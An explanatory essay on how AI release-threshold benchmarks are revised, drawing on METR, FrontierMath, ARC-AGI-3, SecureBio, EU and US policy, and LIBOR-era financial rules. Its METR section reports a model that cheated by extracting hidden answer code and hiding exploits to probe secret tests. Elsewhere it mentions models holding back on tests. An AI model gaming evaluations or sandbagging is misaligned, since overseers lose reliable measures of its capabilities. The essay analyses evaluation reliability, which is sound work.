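# How to change the benchmarks that decide whether an AI system may be released

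## What a threshold benchmark is and where releases depend on one

A threshold benchmark is a test whose result helps decide whether, when and with what safeguards a developer releases an AI system. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, depends on one. It directs US agencies to build a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under an arrangement that applies only to these models, a developer can give the federal government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with outside partners.

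Tests of this kind become less reliable over time. Some answers in the answer key turn out to be wrong. Models improve until they all score near the maximum and the test can no longer distinguish between them, which is known as saturation. Test material also ends up in the text used to train new models, which lets them score well by recalling the answers. Researchers call this contamination. The test's administrator, the body that maintains it and publishes or applies its results, then has to repair, replace or withdraw it. Any of these steps can move a model across the threshold even though the model has not changed. How much that matters depends on what the test consists of and how heavily the release decision relies on it.

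### The parts of a threshold benchmark

People usually quote a benchmark result as a single number, but several choices produce that number and others determine its consequences. A check by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, illustrates all of these choices. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report released with the model in May 2025, Anthropic reported testing whether the model could do substantial software engineering unaided. This mattered to the company because one of its danger thresholds concerned models able to automate AI research.

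The tasks were 42 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of 500 real faults and feature requests from open-source software projects. Anthropic used only problems that annotators had judged would take an engineer more than an hour. These judgments served as a human baseline, which is a record or estimate of how people do on the same work.

A model attempts such tasks within a harness, which is the software, tools, prompts and limits set for the test. The harness determines, for instance, whether the model can run code and how many steps it may take. Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out the model's best performance, including the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget. The two overlap because both include tools, but a single hurried attempt is weak elicitation even with a good harness.

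Scoring turns the model's output into a result. On SWE-bench Verified, a problem counts as solved when the model's change to the code passes the project's automated tests. Anthropic averaged the number of solved problems over ten runs. The cutoff is the score at which the consequence begins, and Anthropic set it at half the problems, or 21 of 42. Claude Opus 4 averaged 16.6. The last part is the decision rule, which states what follows when a model reaches the cutoff. Anthropic treated a score below 21 as one piece of evidence that the model had not yet reached the capability that worried the company.

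The less visible parts of a benchmark, such as how it scores repeated attempts, may change the verdict even when the tasks, the model and the cutoff stay the same. If a model solves any given problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Claude Opus 4's average corresponds to a *p* of about 0.4. If the scoring gave credit for success in either of two attempts, the expected result would be 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, or about 27 of 42 problems, well above the cutoff. The real gain would be smaller, because a model tends to solve some problems every time and others never.

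Companies describe the capability they fear in words, for example the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. That description is usually called a capability threshold. The cutoff is a number on a particular test that stands in for the description, and it can be wrong even when the description is sensible.

### Scores that settle a decision and scores that inform one

A score settles a decision when the decision rule leaves nobody any discretion. In a driving theory test, for example, a candidate who falls one mark short fails. A score is evidence when somebody weighs it against factors such as expert opinion, other test results or the strength of the safeguards, and may reach a conclusion that the score alone would not support.

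When the score alone decides whether a system is released, correcting a single faulty question can reverse the decision. When the score is evidence for people to weigh, they may notice that the test has changed and allow for it. They may also use the change to justify a decision they already preferred, which would be hard for outsiders to detect.

Most company frameworks treat scores as evidence.

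### Company frameworks

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI gives its automated tests "indicator thresholds", which are scores chosen beforehand as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. The results go to an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, which can treat the threshold as crossed or call for deeper testing. The group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

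Google DeepMind works in a similar way. Its Frontier Safety Framework (third version, September 2025) describes "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. Its testers place an alert threshold below each level, so that a model triggers the alert before reaching the level. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity in 2025. DeepMind judged that it had not reached the critical level and released it, but responded to the alert by planning more frequent tests of the hacking ability of the model's successors.

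Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, as version 3.0. The policy distinguishes help with known chemical and biological weapons from help with novel ones, and relies on published Risk Reports in which the company explains how dangerous it believes its models are and why. A test result is one premise in that argument. Anthropic had already moved in this direction under the earlier version. No single score triggered, or could have reversed, its decision to apply stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company stated that it had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but could no longer rule it out.

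In these frameworks, reaching a cutoff mostly starts an inquiry. The company that wrote the threshold, chose the test and wants to sell the model also conducts the inquiry.

### The EU AI Act

European law also uses measurement, though not mainly tests, to classify some general-purpose AI models as models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 51 provides for evaluating these capabilities with suitable technical tools and methods, "including indicators and benchmarks". The European Commission can also put a model in the class, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

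As a shortcut, the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer) to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will be met. The developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, does not carry systemic risk, so the threshold is not conclusive, but it comes closer to settling the matter than any benchmark in the Act. It is also practical because a developer can estimate training compute before the model exists. However, compute measures how much went into the model and gives only a rough indication of what the model can do.

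Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider when it decides for itself. The list includes benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, taking into account how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use. It also includes the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, and the model's reach in the market. The Annex specifies no particular test or passing score. But Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks and indicators when necessary to keep up with technical progress, so it could introduce threshold benchmarks under the Act without a new law.

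A model that reaches the class can still be placed on the market, but Article 55 requires its developer to evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Tests bear more directly on release under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which developers can voluntarily use to show compliance. Developers that sign it define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities and use those tiers to decide whether a model's risk is acceptable.

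Because "high-impact" in the Act means level with the most advanced models, the capability standard implicitly rises whenever the best models improve. A newly trained model could fall short of a standard that an identical one would have met a year earlier, even if no official had amended the rules. The compute figure, by contrast, stays the same until the Commission changes it.

### Executive Order 14409

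Alarm over particular models led to the American order. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview identified thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. An early draft of the order would reportedly have made government vetting mandatory, and a draft that Trump abandoned in May gave the government 90 days with each model. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, calling the reduction to 30 days "a game changer" because developers can now fit the review in with their other preparations for release. Sacks adds, citing the lawyers who draft such orders, that these are calendar days.

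Section 3 set a 60-day deadline and assigned the work to three officials: the Secretary of the Treasury, the Secretary of War acting through the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA, the US signals intelligence service), and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the Director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Under section 3(a), they must "develop and maintain" the classified benchmarking process and determine the threshold for a covered frontier model. They share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order requires them to maintain the process but contains no procedure for revising the test or the threshold.

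The order is less clear than most summaries suggest about whether the Director of NSA sets the threshold or decides whether a given model crosses it. Section 3(a) refers to determining the threshold, then states that "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", in consultation with several other officials. Read strictly, this means the Director sets the threshold, which is how Tom's Hardware interprets it. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, interprets it as giving the Director the final decision on whether a given model crosses the threshold. Section 3(b) does not resolve the question, since it only lets developers "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether a model qualifies.

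The two readings describe different kinds of threshold benchmark. If the Director only sets the cutoff, a model's score could determine its designation almost automatically, but if the Director also designates each model after consulting colleagues, the score may only be evidence. In practice, the same office probably does both, and the distinction will matter only when a model scores near the cutoff or someone changes the test.

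Designation has modest formal consequences. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The period ends when those partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. Under Section 3(c), none of this authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Under Section 5, the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so a developer who thinks a faulty test has misclassified its model would get no remedy from the order itself.

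The published text gives only the threshold benchmark's subject (advanced cyber capabilities), the officials in charge and an outline of the decision rule. The benchmark is classified, so the public cannot see its tasks, harness, elicitation, scoring, cutoff or any human baseline.

Even the outline of the decision rule leaves it unclear whether incremental versions of existing models are covered. Sacks wrote that the framework is meant for models that represent "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", and not for incremental versions, but the order contains no such exemption. A successor that scores slightly higher than a designated model on the same test would qualify under section 3, because it is also above the threshold, but might not on Sacks's account. The framework the agencies later wrote may resolve this, but outsiders cannot check.

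The agencies finished that framework by the 1 August deadline. Two days later a White House official confirmed this without describing the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported the same day in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, that the framework itself was unclassified but not public, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. By late August the testing programme was under way, with the NSA in a key role. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*.

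On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not yet released the framework. It was still unpublished on 13 October, the date of the latest report on this, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed as unknown which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. That is a claim about how the programme works in practice, since the order explicitly disclaims licensing, and it is hard to assess while the terms are unpublished.

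Some members of Congress want to drop the disclaimer. On 10 November Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before first release and again after substantial modifications. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a 30-day review with a possible 30-day extension. The review would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyber threats. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying a model, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The bill went to committee. If it became law, which models count as covered would matter far more than it does under the order, and so would any error in the test used to decide that.

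The White House AI accord is a voluntary agreement separate from the framework. On 3 December, officials and six signatory companies set dates for carrying it out, including the end of 2026 for hiring an external auditor to monitor model safety, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These dates do not depend on how any model scores.

### Whether benchmarks should decide releases at all

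There is a serious case that benchmarks are too weak to support release decisions. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that testing can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. A model that fails a hacking test may lack the skill, but it may also have had a poor harness or too few attempts, or have recognised the test and held back. The same model may pass a month later with better tools. High scores can also mislead, because the test material was in the training data or because the scoring accepts bad solutions. And a developer that knows the cutoff has a reason to train or configure the model to score just below it, which may leave the underlying danger unchanged.

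On this view, a cutoff gives false precision to a question that needs expert judgement about the model, its likely users and the defences around it.

Defenders of thresholds usually accept most of that but ask what the judgement would rest on. Experts who decide without a stated test are just as ignorant of a model's upper limits, and they leave less for others to examine. If a company has named its test and cutoff in advance, outsiders can ask why it released a model that scored above the line, and they may be able to rerun the test. Almost any release is consistent with a promise only to consider the evidence carefully. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly argues that AI's high-stakes outputs should be supported by verifiable evidence rather than accepted entirely on institutional faith.

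The reply is right about judgement, but it only helps if someone independent can see the test. Hickok complains that researchers, journalists and smaller companies cannot know what the American threshold is, how officials set it or how consistently they apply it. A secret benchmark can have every technical weakness the critics describe, while outsiders can do much less of the checking that was supposed to make up for those weaknesses.

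The objection also applies more strongly to using a benchmark to clear a model for release than to using one to require safeguards. If a model breaks into well-defended systems under test conditions, and the testers have ruled out leaked answers and faulty scoring, then it has that ability, and a rule that requires safeguards at that point is justified. Clearing a model because it failed the test is much harder to justify, since that requires evidence that the tasks covered the relevant skills, that elicitation was strong, and that the model was trying. An administrator who revises a test should therefore worry most about changes that let more models score below the threshold.

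## What counts as a change to a benchmark

An administrator changes a threshold benchmark by altering anything that helps produce a model's result or determines its consequences. The most obvious change is rewriting a task. Giving the model a better harness or a larger computing budget is also a change, because it can raise the model's score. So is lowering the cutoff, which can impose new obligations on a developer.

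The administrator can work out the effect of some of these changes by recalculating earlier results from its records, but for others it has to test the models again.

| Part that changes | Example | Can the administrator recalculate old results? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tasks | Correcting the answer key or a task's wording | Yes for the key, if it kept the models' answers; no for the wording |
| Set of tasks | Removing faulty tasks or adding harder ones | Yes for removals, no for additions |
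| Harness | Letting the model keep its notes between steps | No |
| Elicitation | Allowing ten attempts where there was one | No |
| Scoring rule | Counting cheating as failure | Yes, from recorded runs |
| Human baseline | Revising how long experts need for a task | Yes |
| Cutoff | Moving it from 60% to 75% | Scores stay the same |
| Decision rule | Making a voluntary review mandatory | Scores stay the same |

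A new cutoff or decision rule changes the benchmark, even though it doesn't change any scores. For instance, if the American AI Security Act became law, a score above the cutoff on the same cyber test would have much more serious consequences for a developer.

### When a change is material

A change is material if it could alter the release decision for some plausible model, including one that could be built while the test is still in use. The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it is material.

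Suppose a test has 50 tasks and a cutoff of 60%, and the developer of any model that reaches the cutoff has to add safeguards or submit to review. Ten of the tasks have faulty scoring code that rejects every answer, including the right one. A model that solves 28 of the other 40 tasks scores 56%, which is below the cutoff. The administrator then discovers the fault and removes the ten tasks, which raises the model's score to 70%. The correction moved the model across the cutoff even though its answers stayed the same.

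To keep the cutoff as strict as before, the administrator would have to raise it to 30 out of 40, or 75%. More generally, if *b* of a test's *N* tasks are impossible to pass and the cutoff is a fraction *c*, a model needs *cN* correct answers before those tasks are removed and only *c*(*N* − *b*) afterwards. In the example, the requirement drops from 30 to 24, so every model with 24 to 29 correct answers goes from failing to passing.

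Whether the administrator should want the old meaning depends on where the 60% came from. It may have set the cutoff after studying models that solved about 30 of these tasks and finding them dangerous, in which case 75% preserves what it learned. Or it may have reasoned in the abstract that a model able to do 60% of such work needs safeguards. Then the faulty test was too lenient from the start, and leaving the cutoff at 60% applies the rule as intended for the first time. (The example also assumes that all the tasks are equally hard. When they are not, keeping the meaning takes a statistical conversion between versions.)

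Repairing the ten graders would affect the model's score less predictably than removing the tasks. The model may have solved anywhere from none to all ten of those tasks, so its score on the repaired test could be between 56% and 76%.

Faults can also raise a model's score. If the graders for ten of the 50 tasks accepted every answer, a model that solved 22 of the 40 sound tasks would score 32 out of 50, or 64%. Removing the faulty tasks would lower its score to 55%, and it would no longer trigger the safeguards. This is an honest correction, but it is a loosening change, meaning that fewer models trigger safeguards or review. Removing the impossible tasks was also an honest correction, but it was a tightening change, since more models trigger them.

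This definition covers even small edits, which may seem too broad. Suppose a model solves 30 of 50 tasks and the administrator removes one of the tasks it solved. Its score drops from 60% to 29 of 49, or 59.2%. Treating that removal as material seems right where the score alone settles the decision. Where the score is only evidence, a shift of less than one point should rarely change anyone's mind, so the same edit may not be material. Fixing a typing error in the documentation is immaterial under either kind of rule.

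### New tasks and new human baselines

Administrators of several prominent AI tests have published revisions with enough data to show these effects. These tests at most inform decisions about models, and none is a legal threshold, so the cutoffs in the examples are hypothetical.

METR, a non-profit that tests how much AI models can do on their own, reports its results as time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which changed several parts of the test at once. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, raising the total from 170 to 228. It revised another 53, giving 27 a new definition, 13 a new estimate of the human time and 13 both. Most of the removals and revisions addressed confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or tasks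 on which a model could easily get credit without doing the work. METR also replaced its own test harness, Vivaria, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

The human times matter more in this test than in most because the score is measured in them. If METR raises its figure for how long a task takes an expert from three hours to six, a model that solves the task can gain a longer horizon without doing anything new. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the new suite that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest.

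The effects varied widely between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose only slightly, from 56 to 60 minutes, while GPT-5 rose 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. Two older versions of GPT-4 fell, one from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes and the other from 5.4 to 3.5. With a cutoff of three hours, the revision would have tightened the test, because GPT-5 would have risen above the cutoff. With a cutoff of five minutes, it would have loosened the test, because both versions of GPT-4 would have fallen below it. An administrator therefore cannot say whether a revision tightens or loosens a test without knowing the cutoff.

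METR points out that the new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals. For example, GPT-5's new estimate of 214 minutes is within its old interval of 68 to 281 minutes. This is reassuring for someone studying the overall trend, but if the decision rule uses the single best estimate, a shift within the interval can still reverse the outcome. One of the method's main developers warned in a post on its limitations (METR, 2026) that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

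Changing the tasks and the harness at once makes it hard to tell which of them changed a score. METR therefore ran five models on the old tasks in both harnesses, Vivaria and Inspect. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 122 in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect. Only o3 and GPT-4o showed statistically significant differences in task scores, and both scored higher in Vivaria. METR also ran three models on the new tasks in both harnesses, and each model's results were nearly the same in both. METR concluded that the change of tasks and random variation between runs explained most of the difference in results.

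Checks like this require access to the old models. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its first version, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others and the oldest needed substantial changes to the software around them. An administrator that wants to compare two versions has to run both while the models are available.

### One term in a formula

On 3 March 2026 METR cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% without touching a task. It had found a mistake in the statistics. To calculate a horizon, METR fits a curve to a model's results, in which the probability of success on a task that takes a human time *t* is

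σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure contained an extra term that penalised steep curves, so every curve came out slightly too shallow. The strongest models succeed at most of the tasks, which leaves few failures to fix where their curve reaches 50%. A shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the mistake lengthened their horizons. It tended to shorten the horizons of weak models.

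The edit was tiny, but a model that the faulty formula put at 14 hours could have come out at 11.2 hours once METR corrected the formula. Under a 12-hour cutoff, the safeguards would no longer have applied to that model. The correction loosened the test at the top of the scale, where anyone worried about dangerous autonomy would probably put a cutoff.

METR (2026) later examined other choices that would have been just as reasonable. After the fix, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Using only METR's private tasks would have given 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of public AI research tasks, which Anthropic told METR it had not trained on. Capping every task at eight hours, on the theory that METR had overestimated how long the longest ones take, would have reduced the horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%. METR believes the choice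 of tasks creates more uncertainty than any of the statistical choices. It also observes that results grow more sensitive to such choices as models approach the upper limit of the suite. So an edit that was immaterial when an administrator first considered it may be material a year later.

### Corrections to FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI once estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about one problem in 20 had an error. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in a notice dated 11 May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that corrected scores would follow a human review. The second version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and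 removed 12, leaving 338, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

Tier 4, the hardest part, shows how much such a correction can change a score. Epoch removed seven of its 50 problems, corrected twelve and left 31 unchanged. A hypothetical model that had solved 20 of those 31 and got no credit on the faulty problems would have scored 40% on the old version. On the corrected set of 43, it would score 47% if it solved none of the twelve repaired problems and 74% if it solved them all. The model would have to take the test again before anyone could tell whether it met a 60% cutoff. Comparing it with other models would not help much, because several models can cross the cutoff even if the ranking stays the same.

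Epoch AI had handled a smaller correction differently in January. The change log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes faults in two problems. In one, the grader was wrong, so Epoch regraded its saved answers. In the other, the problem statement was wrong, so Epoch gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10% on the tier. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 solved it.

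The 10% limit amounts to a judgement about which score changes matter. One problem in a set of about 50 is worth two percentage points, so a model that Epoch didn't rerun could have reached roughly 12% at most. That wouldn't matter for a cutoff at 50%, but if the cutoff were 11%, Epoch would have had to rerun the weaker models too.

### The same model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize, puts models into unfamiliar puzzle games without telling them the rules. Its deliberately plain harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest part of the game record when the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company's researchers kept the reasoning and summarised long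 records instead.

ARC Prize then tested OpenAI's next flagship model with both harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations. These are Astra's best scores with each harness, and it achieved them at different settings for how much it reasons.

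Those settings are part of elicitation, and their effect depended heavily on the harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort, 38.6% at medium, 54.8% at high and 62.7% at the maximum. With reasoning turned off it scored 35.2%, better than at low effort. On the Provider Adapter harness, all six settings scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. Astra would therefore have reached a 50% cutoff at only the three highest settings on the Standard harness, but at every setting on the Provider Adapter harness. A rule that named the test and the cutoff but not the harness would not determine a result.

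The press soon compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison, which TNW itself had published, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, still a large improvement.

ARC Prize reasonably keeps a common, minimal harness so that comparisons between companies' models are fair. OpenAI argues, also reasonably, that results matter most when the settings match the ones customers use. For a release decision, OpenAI's argument seems stronger, because a model that is dangerous only with good tools is still dangerous in a product that includes them. But on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI was looking for settings that raise a score, while a company that wanted to stay below a cutoff would benefit from a harness that discards the model's reasoning.

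The human baseline can also be defined in more than one way. ARC Prize, which tested about 500 members of the public, says people can solve all of the games. It compares models with the median number of moves among players who completed each level, which leaves out everyone who gave up. OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester would have scored 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a lower human figure, but both descriptions can be true. A rule that applied safeguards once a model "matched humans" could take effect at either level unless it specified which.

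### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the scoring rule alone can change a result. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated in the same type of harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. METR (2026) published three time horizons from the same runs, one for each way of scoring the cheating attempts. These horizons fall on both sides of a hypothetical 16-hour cutoff.

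| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | With a 16-hour cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given | Above |

The standard rule would clear the model, and either of the others would trigger safeguards. The intervals for the first two results both include the 16-hour threshold, so even those results leave it uncertain which side the model belongs on. METR regards none of the three results as a robust measurement. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR tracks these results, has carried a notice since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

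None of the three ways to score cheating is clearly right. Counting it as failure assumes that the model could not have done the task properly, which may be false. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as successes credits the model with engineering it never did. The best choice probably depends on which danger the test is meant to detect. Stealing the answer is little evidence that a model can automate AI research, but breaking into the scoring system does demonstrate skill relevant to cyber attacks.

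The measurement had broken down, so METR relied on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The drawback is that this conclusion rested partly on information from the company under evaluation. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

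### Changes that nobody announces

All of those changes came with an explanation, but a benchmark can also change without anyone deciding to revise it. Many benchmarks use a language model to mark written answers, for example, and the company that provides the model may update it under the same name. If the updated model accepts one in ten of the answers that its predecessor would have rejected, a system that used to score 56% would score 60.4%, enough to cross a 60% cutoff. The administrator might mistake this for an improvement in the system.

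Screening for cheating has the same weakness. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and people then review the flagged runs. A run that the software misses counts as a success unless a manual check catches it. Counting cheating runs as successes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated time horizon from 11 hours to more than 270.

Sometimes the system changes while the test stays fixed. A developer can adjust a model that people use over the internet, or the filters around it, at any time. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tracks these changes with BioTIER, a set of 542 biology prompts. One score records how often a system refuses hazardous requests, and another records how often it answers benign or borderline ones. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the benign and borderline prompts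 on 29 October and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing nearly all the hazardous ones. Grok 4.7's refusal rate on hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80% over about a month. In earlier work, SecureBio saw Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal score rise from 46% to 74%.

For Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, the difference was in how often filters outside the model blocked requests. Most of the other systems SecureBio tracks have been steady. Still, if a release rule had required a system to refuse at least 85% of hazardous prompts, Grok 4.7 would have met it in early October and failed it by early November, with no change of name. BioTIER measures safeguards, not underlying knowledge, so these shifts do not show that the models became more or less capable. But they do show that the results of a safeguard test run at launch can soon be out of date.

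When a benchmark score changes, the administrator needs to know whether the test or the system changed. One way to find out is to keep a reference model, stored in files that the administrator holds and nobody can alter, and run it regularly in the same harness. If the reference model's score shifts by more than its normal variation, something in the test has changed. If its score stays within that range while a commercial system's score changes, it is more likely that the developer changed the system. Storing the answers also helps, because the administrator can mark the same answers with the old and new grading models.

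### Version numbers and change logs

Maintainers usually keep track of changes by giving each edition of a test a version number and recording the differences in a log. Epoch's log for FrontierMath lists the date of the second version, the number of problems corrected and removed in each part, and a link to the first version. ARC Prize has promised to label its results by harness, and it explains the two conditions beside the scores on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. In its log entry for the March correction, METR states only that a mistake had affected the measurements. Anyone with a cutoff would need to know the size and direction of the effect, which readers had to look for elsewhere.

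A version number for a threshold benchmark has to cover more than the questions. Epoch AI's instructions for FrontierMath limit the model to one million tokens, the units of text that it reads and writes, and require it to submit an answer once it has used 660,000. For its FrontierMath Erdős test, Epoch allows one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Doubling any of these limits could raise scores without changing the problems, so it calls for a new version just as a new problem would. A change to the grading model, the human baseline, the cutoff or the decision rule also calls for a new version.

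Maintenance was a weak point well before these revisions. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 AI benchmarks against 46 good practices, giving 15 points for a fully met criterion and treating an average of 10 as reasonably good. The average for maintenance was 9.6 overall and 9.1 for benchmarks aimed at foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI systems. To meet the maintenance criteria, developers only had to check that the code still worked, keep a channel open for users to report problems, and name a person to contact. The study did not score versioning, and it set no criteria for retirement because it examined only benchmarks in active use.

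Reuel and colleagues advise administrators to mark a minor update with a new version of the affected task, and to release a new version of the whole benchmark for a major one. Their example of a minor update is the removal of faulty prompts. That is sensible for a research benchmark, where one faulty question among hundreds hardly affects anyone. But in the worked example, which concerns a threshold benchmark, the same edit raised the model's score from 56% to 70%. The administrator of a threshold benchmark should therefore number versions by their possible effect on a decision, and record in the log which recent models would move from one side of the threshold to the other.

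## How financial reference benchmarks are changed and withdrawn

Finance has had written rules for changing benchmarks since 2013. A financial reference benchmark is a published rate or index that determines what one party to a contract pays the other. The best known was LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, a family of interest rates meant to show what large banks paid to borrow from each other. For example, a company might have taken out a five-year loan at three-month dollar LIBOR plus two percentage points. If LIBOR was 4% at the start of a quarter, the company paid interest at 6% a year for that quarter. The loan's rate was then reset using the new LIBOR figure at the start of the next quarter.

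The parties use an outside figure so that neither has to trust the other to name a fair rate. This gives the benchmark's administrator power over both of them. If the administrator adopts a formula that raises the benchmark by a quarter of a percentage point, the company pays the lender $25,000 more a year, although it has borrowed no more and market rates have not moved. Most of the rules make sense as a response to that problem. AI tests share it only in part, because they have no lender and borrower.

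### How banks manipulated LIBOR

Every London business day, each bank on a LIBOR panel estimated the rate at which it could borrow from other banks in a given currency for a given period. With 16 banks on the dollar panel, the administrator dropped the four highest and four lowest estimates and averaged the other eight to get LIBOR. Many of these banks also held contracts whose payouts depended on LIBOR, and their traders asked the colleagues who submitted the estimates to raise or lower them. If a bank's estimate stayed among the middle eight, changing it by 0.08 percentage points would move LIBOR by 0.01 points, which is worth $2.5 million over three months on contracts with a face value of $100 billion. During the financial crisis, some banks also submitted low estimates to look healthier than they were. US and British regulators fined three banks a total of more than $2.6 billion between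 June 2012 and February 2013, according to the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO, 2013).

IOSCO responded with its Principles for Financial Benchmarks. Gary Gensler, then chair of the US derivatives regulator, welcomed the requirement to anchor benchmarks in observable transactions, Mondo Visione (2013) reported. LIBOR had trouble meeting that requirement even when banks reported honestly. By the 2010s banks made few unsecured three-month loans to one another, so the panel was mostly estimating a rate at which hardly anyone lent.

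### The IOSCO Principles that govern change

The 19 Principles are voluntary, and IOSCO expects administrators to apply them in proportion to a benchmark's size and risks. Five of them deal most directly with change.

Under Principle 5, the administrator should set up an oversight function, such as a committee, to challenge its work. The overseers periodically review the benchmark's definition and method, and approve the procedures for ending it. They also examine proposed changes and can have the administrator consult users about them, but the Principle doesn't expressly let them veto a change in method. If the administrator's ownership or other business creates a conflict of interest, the oversight should be independent and include a balanced range of users and data suppliers.

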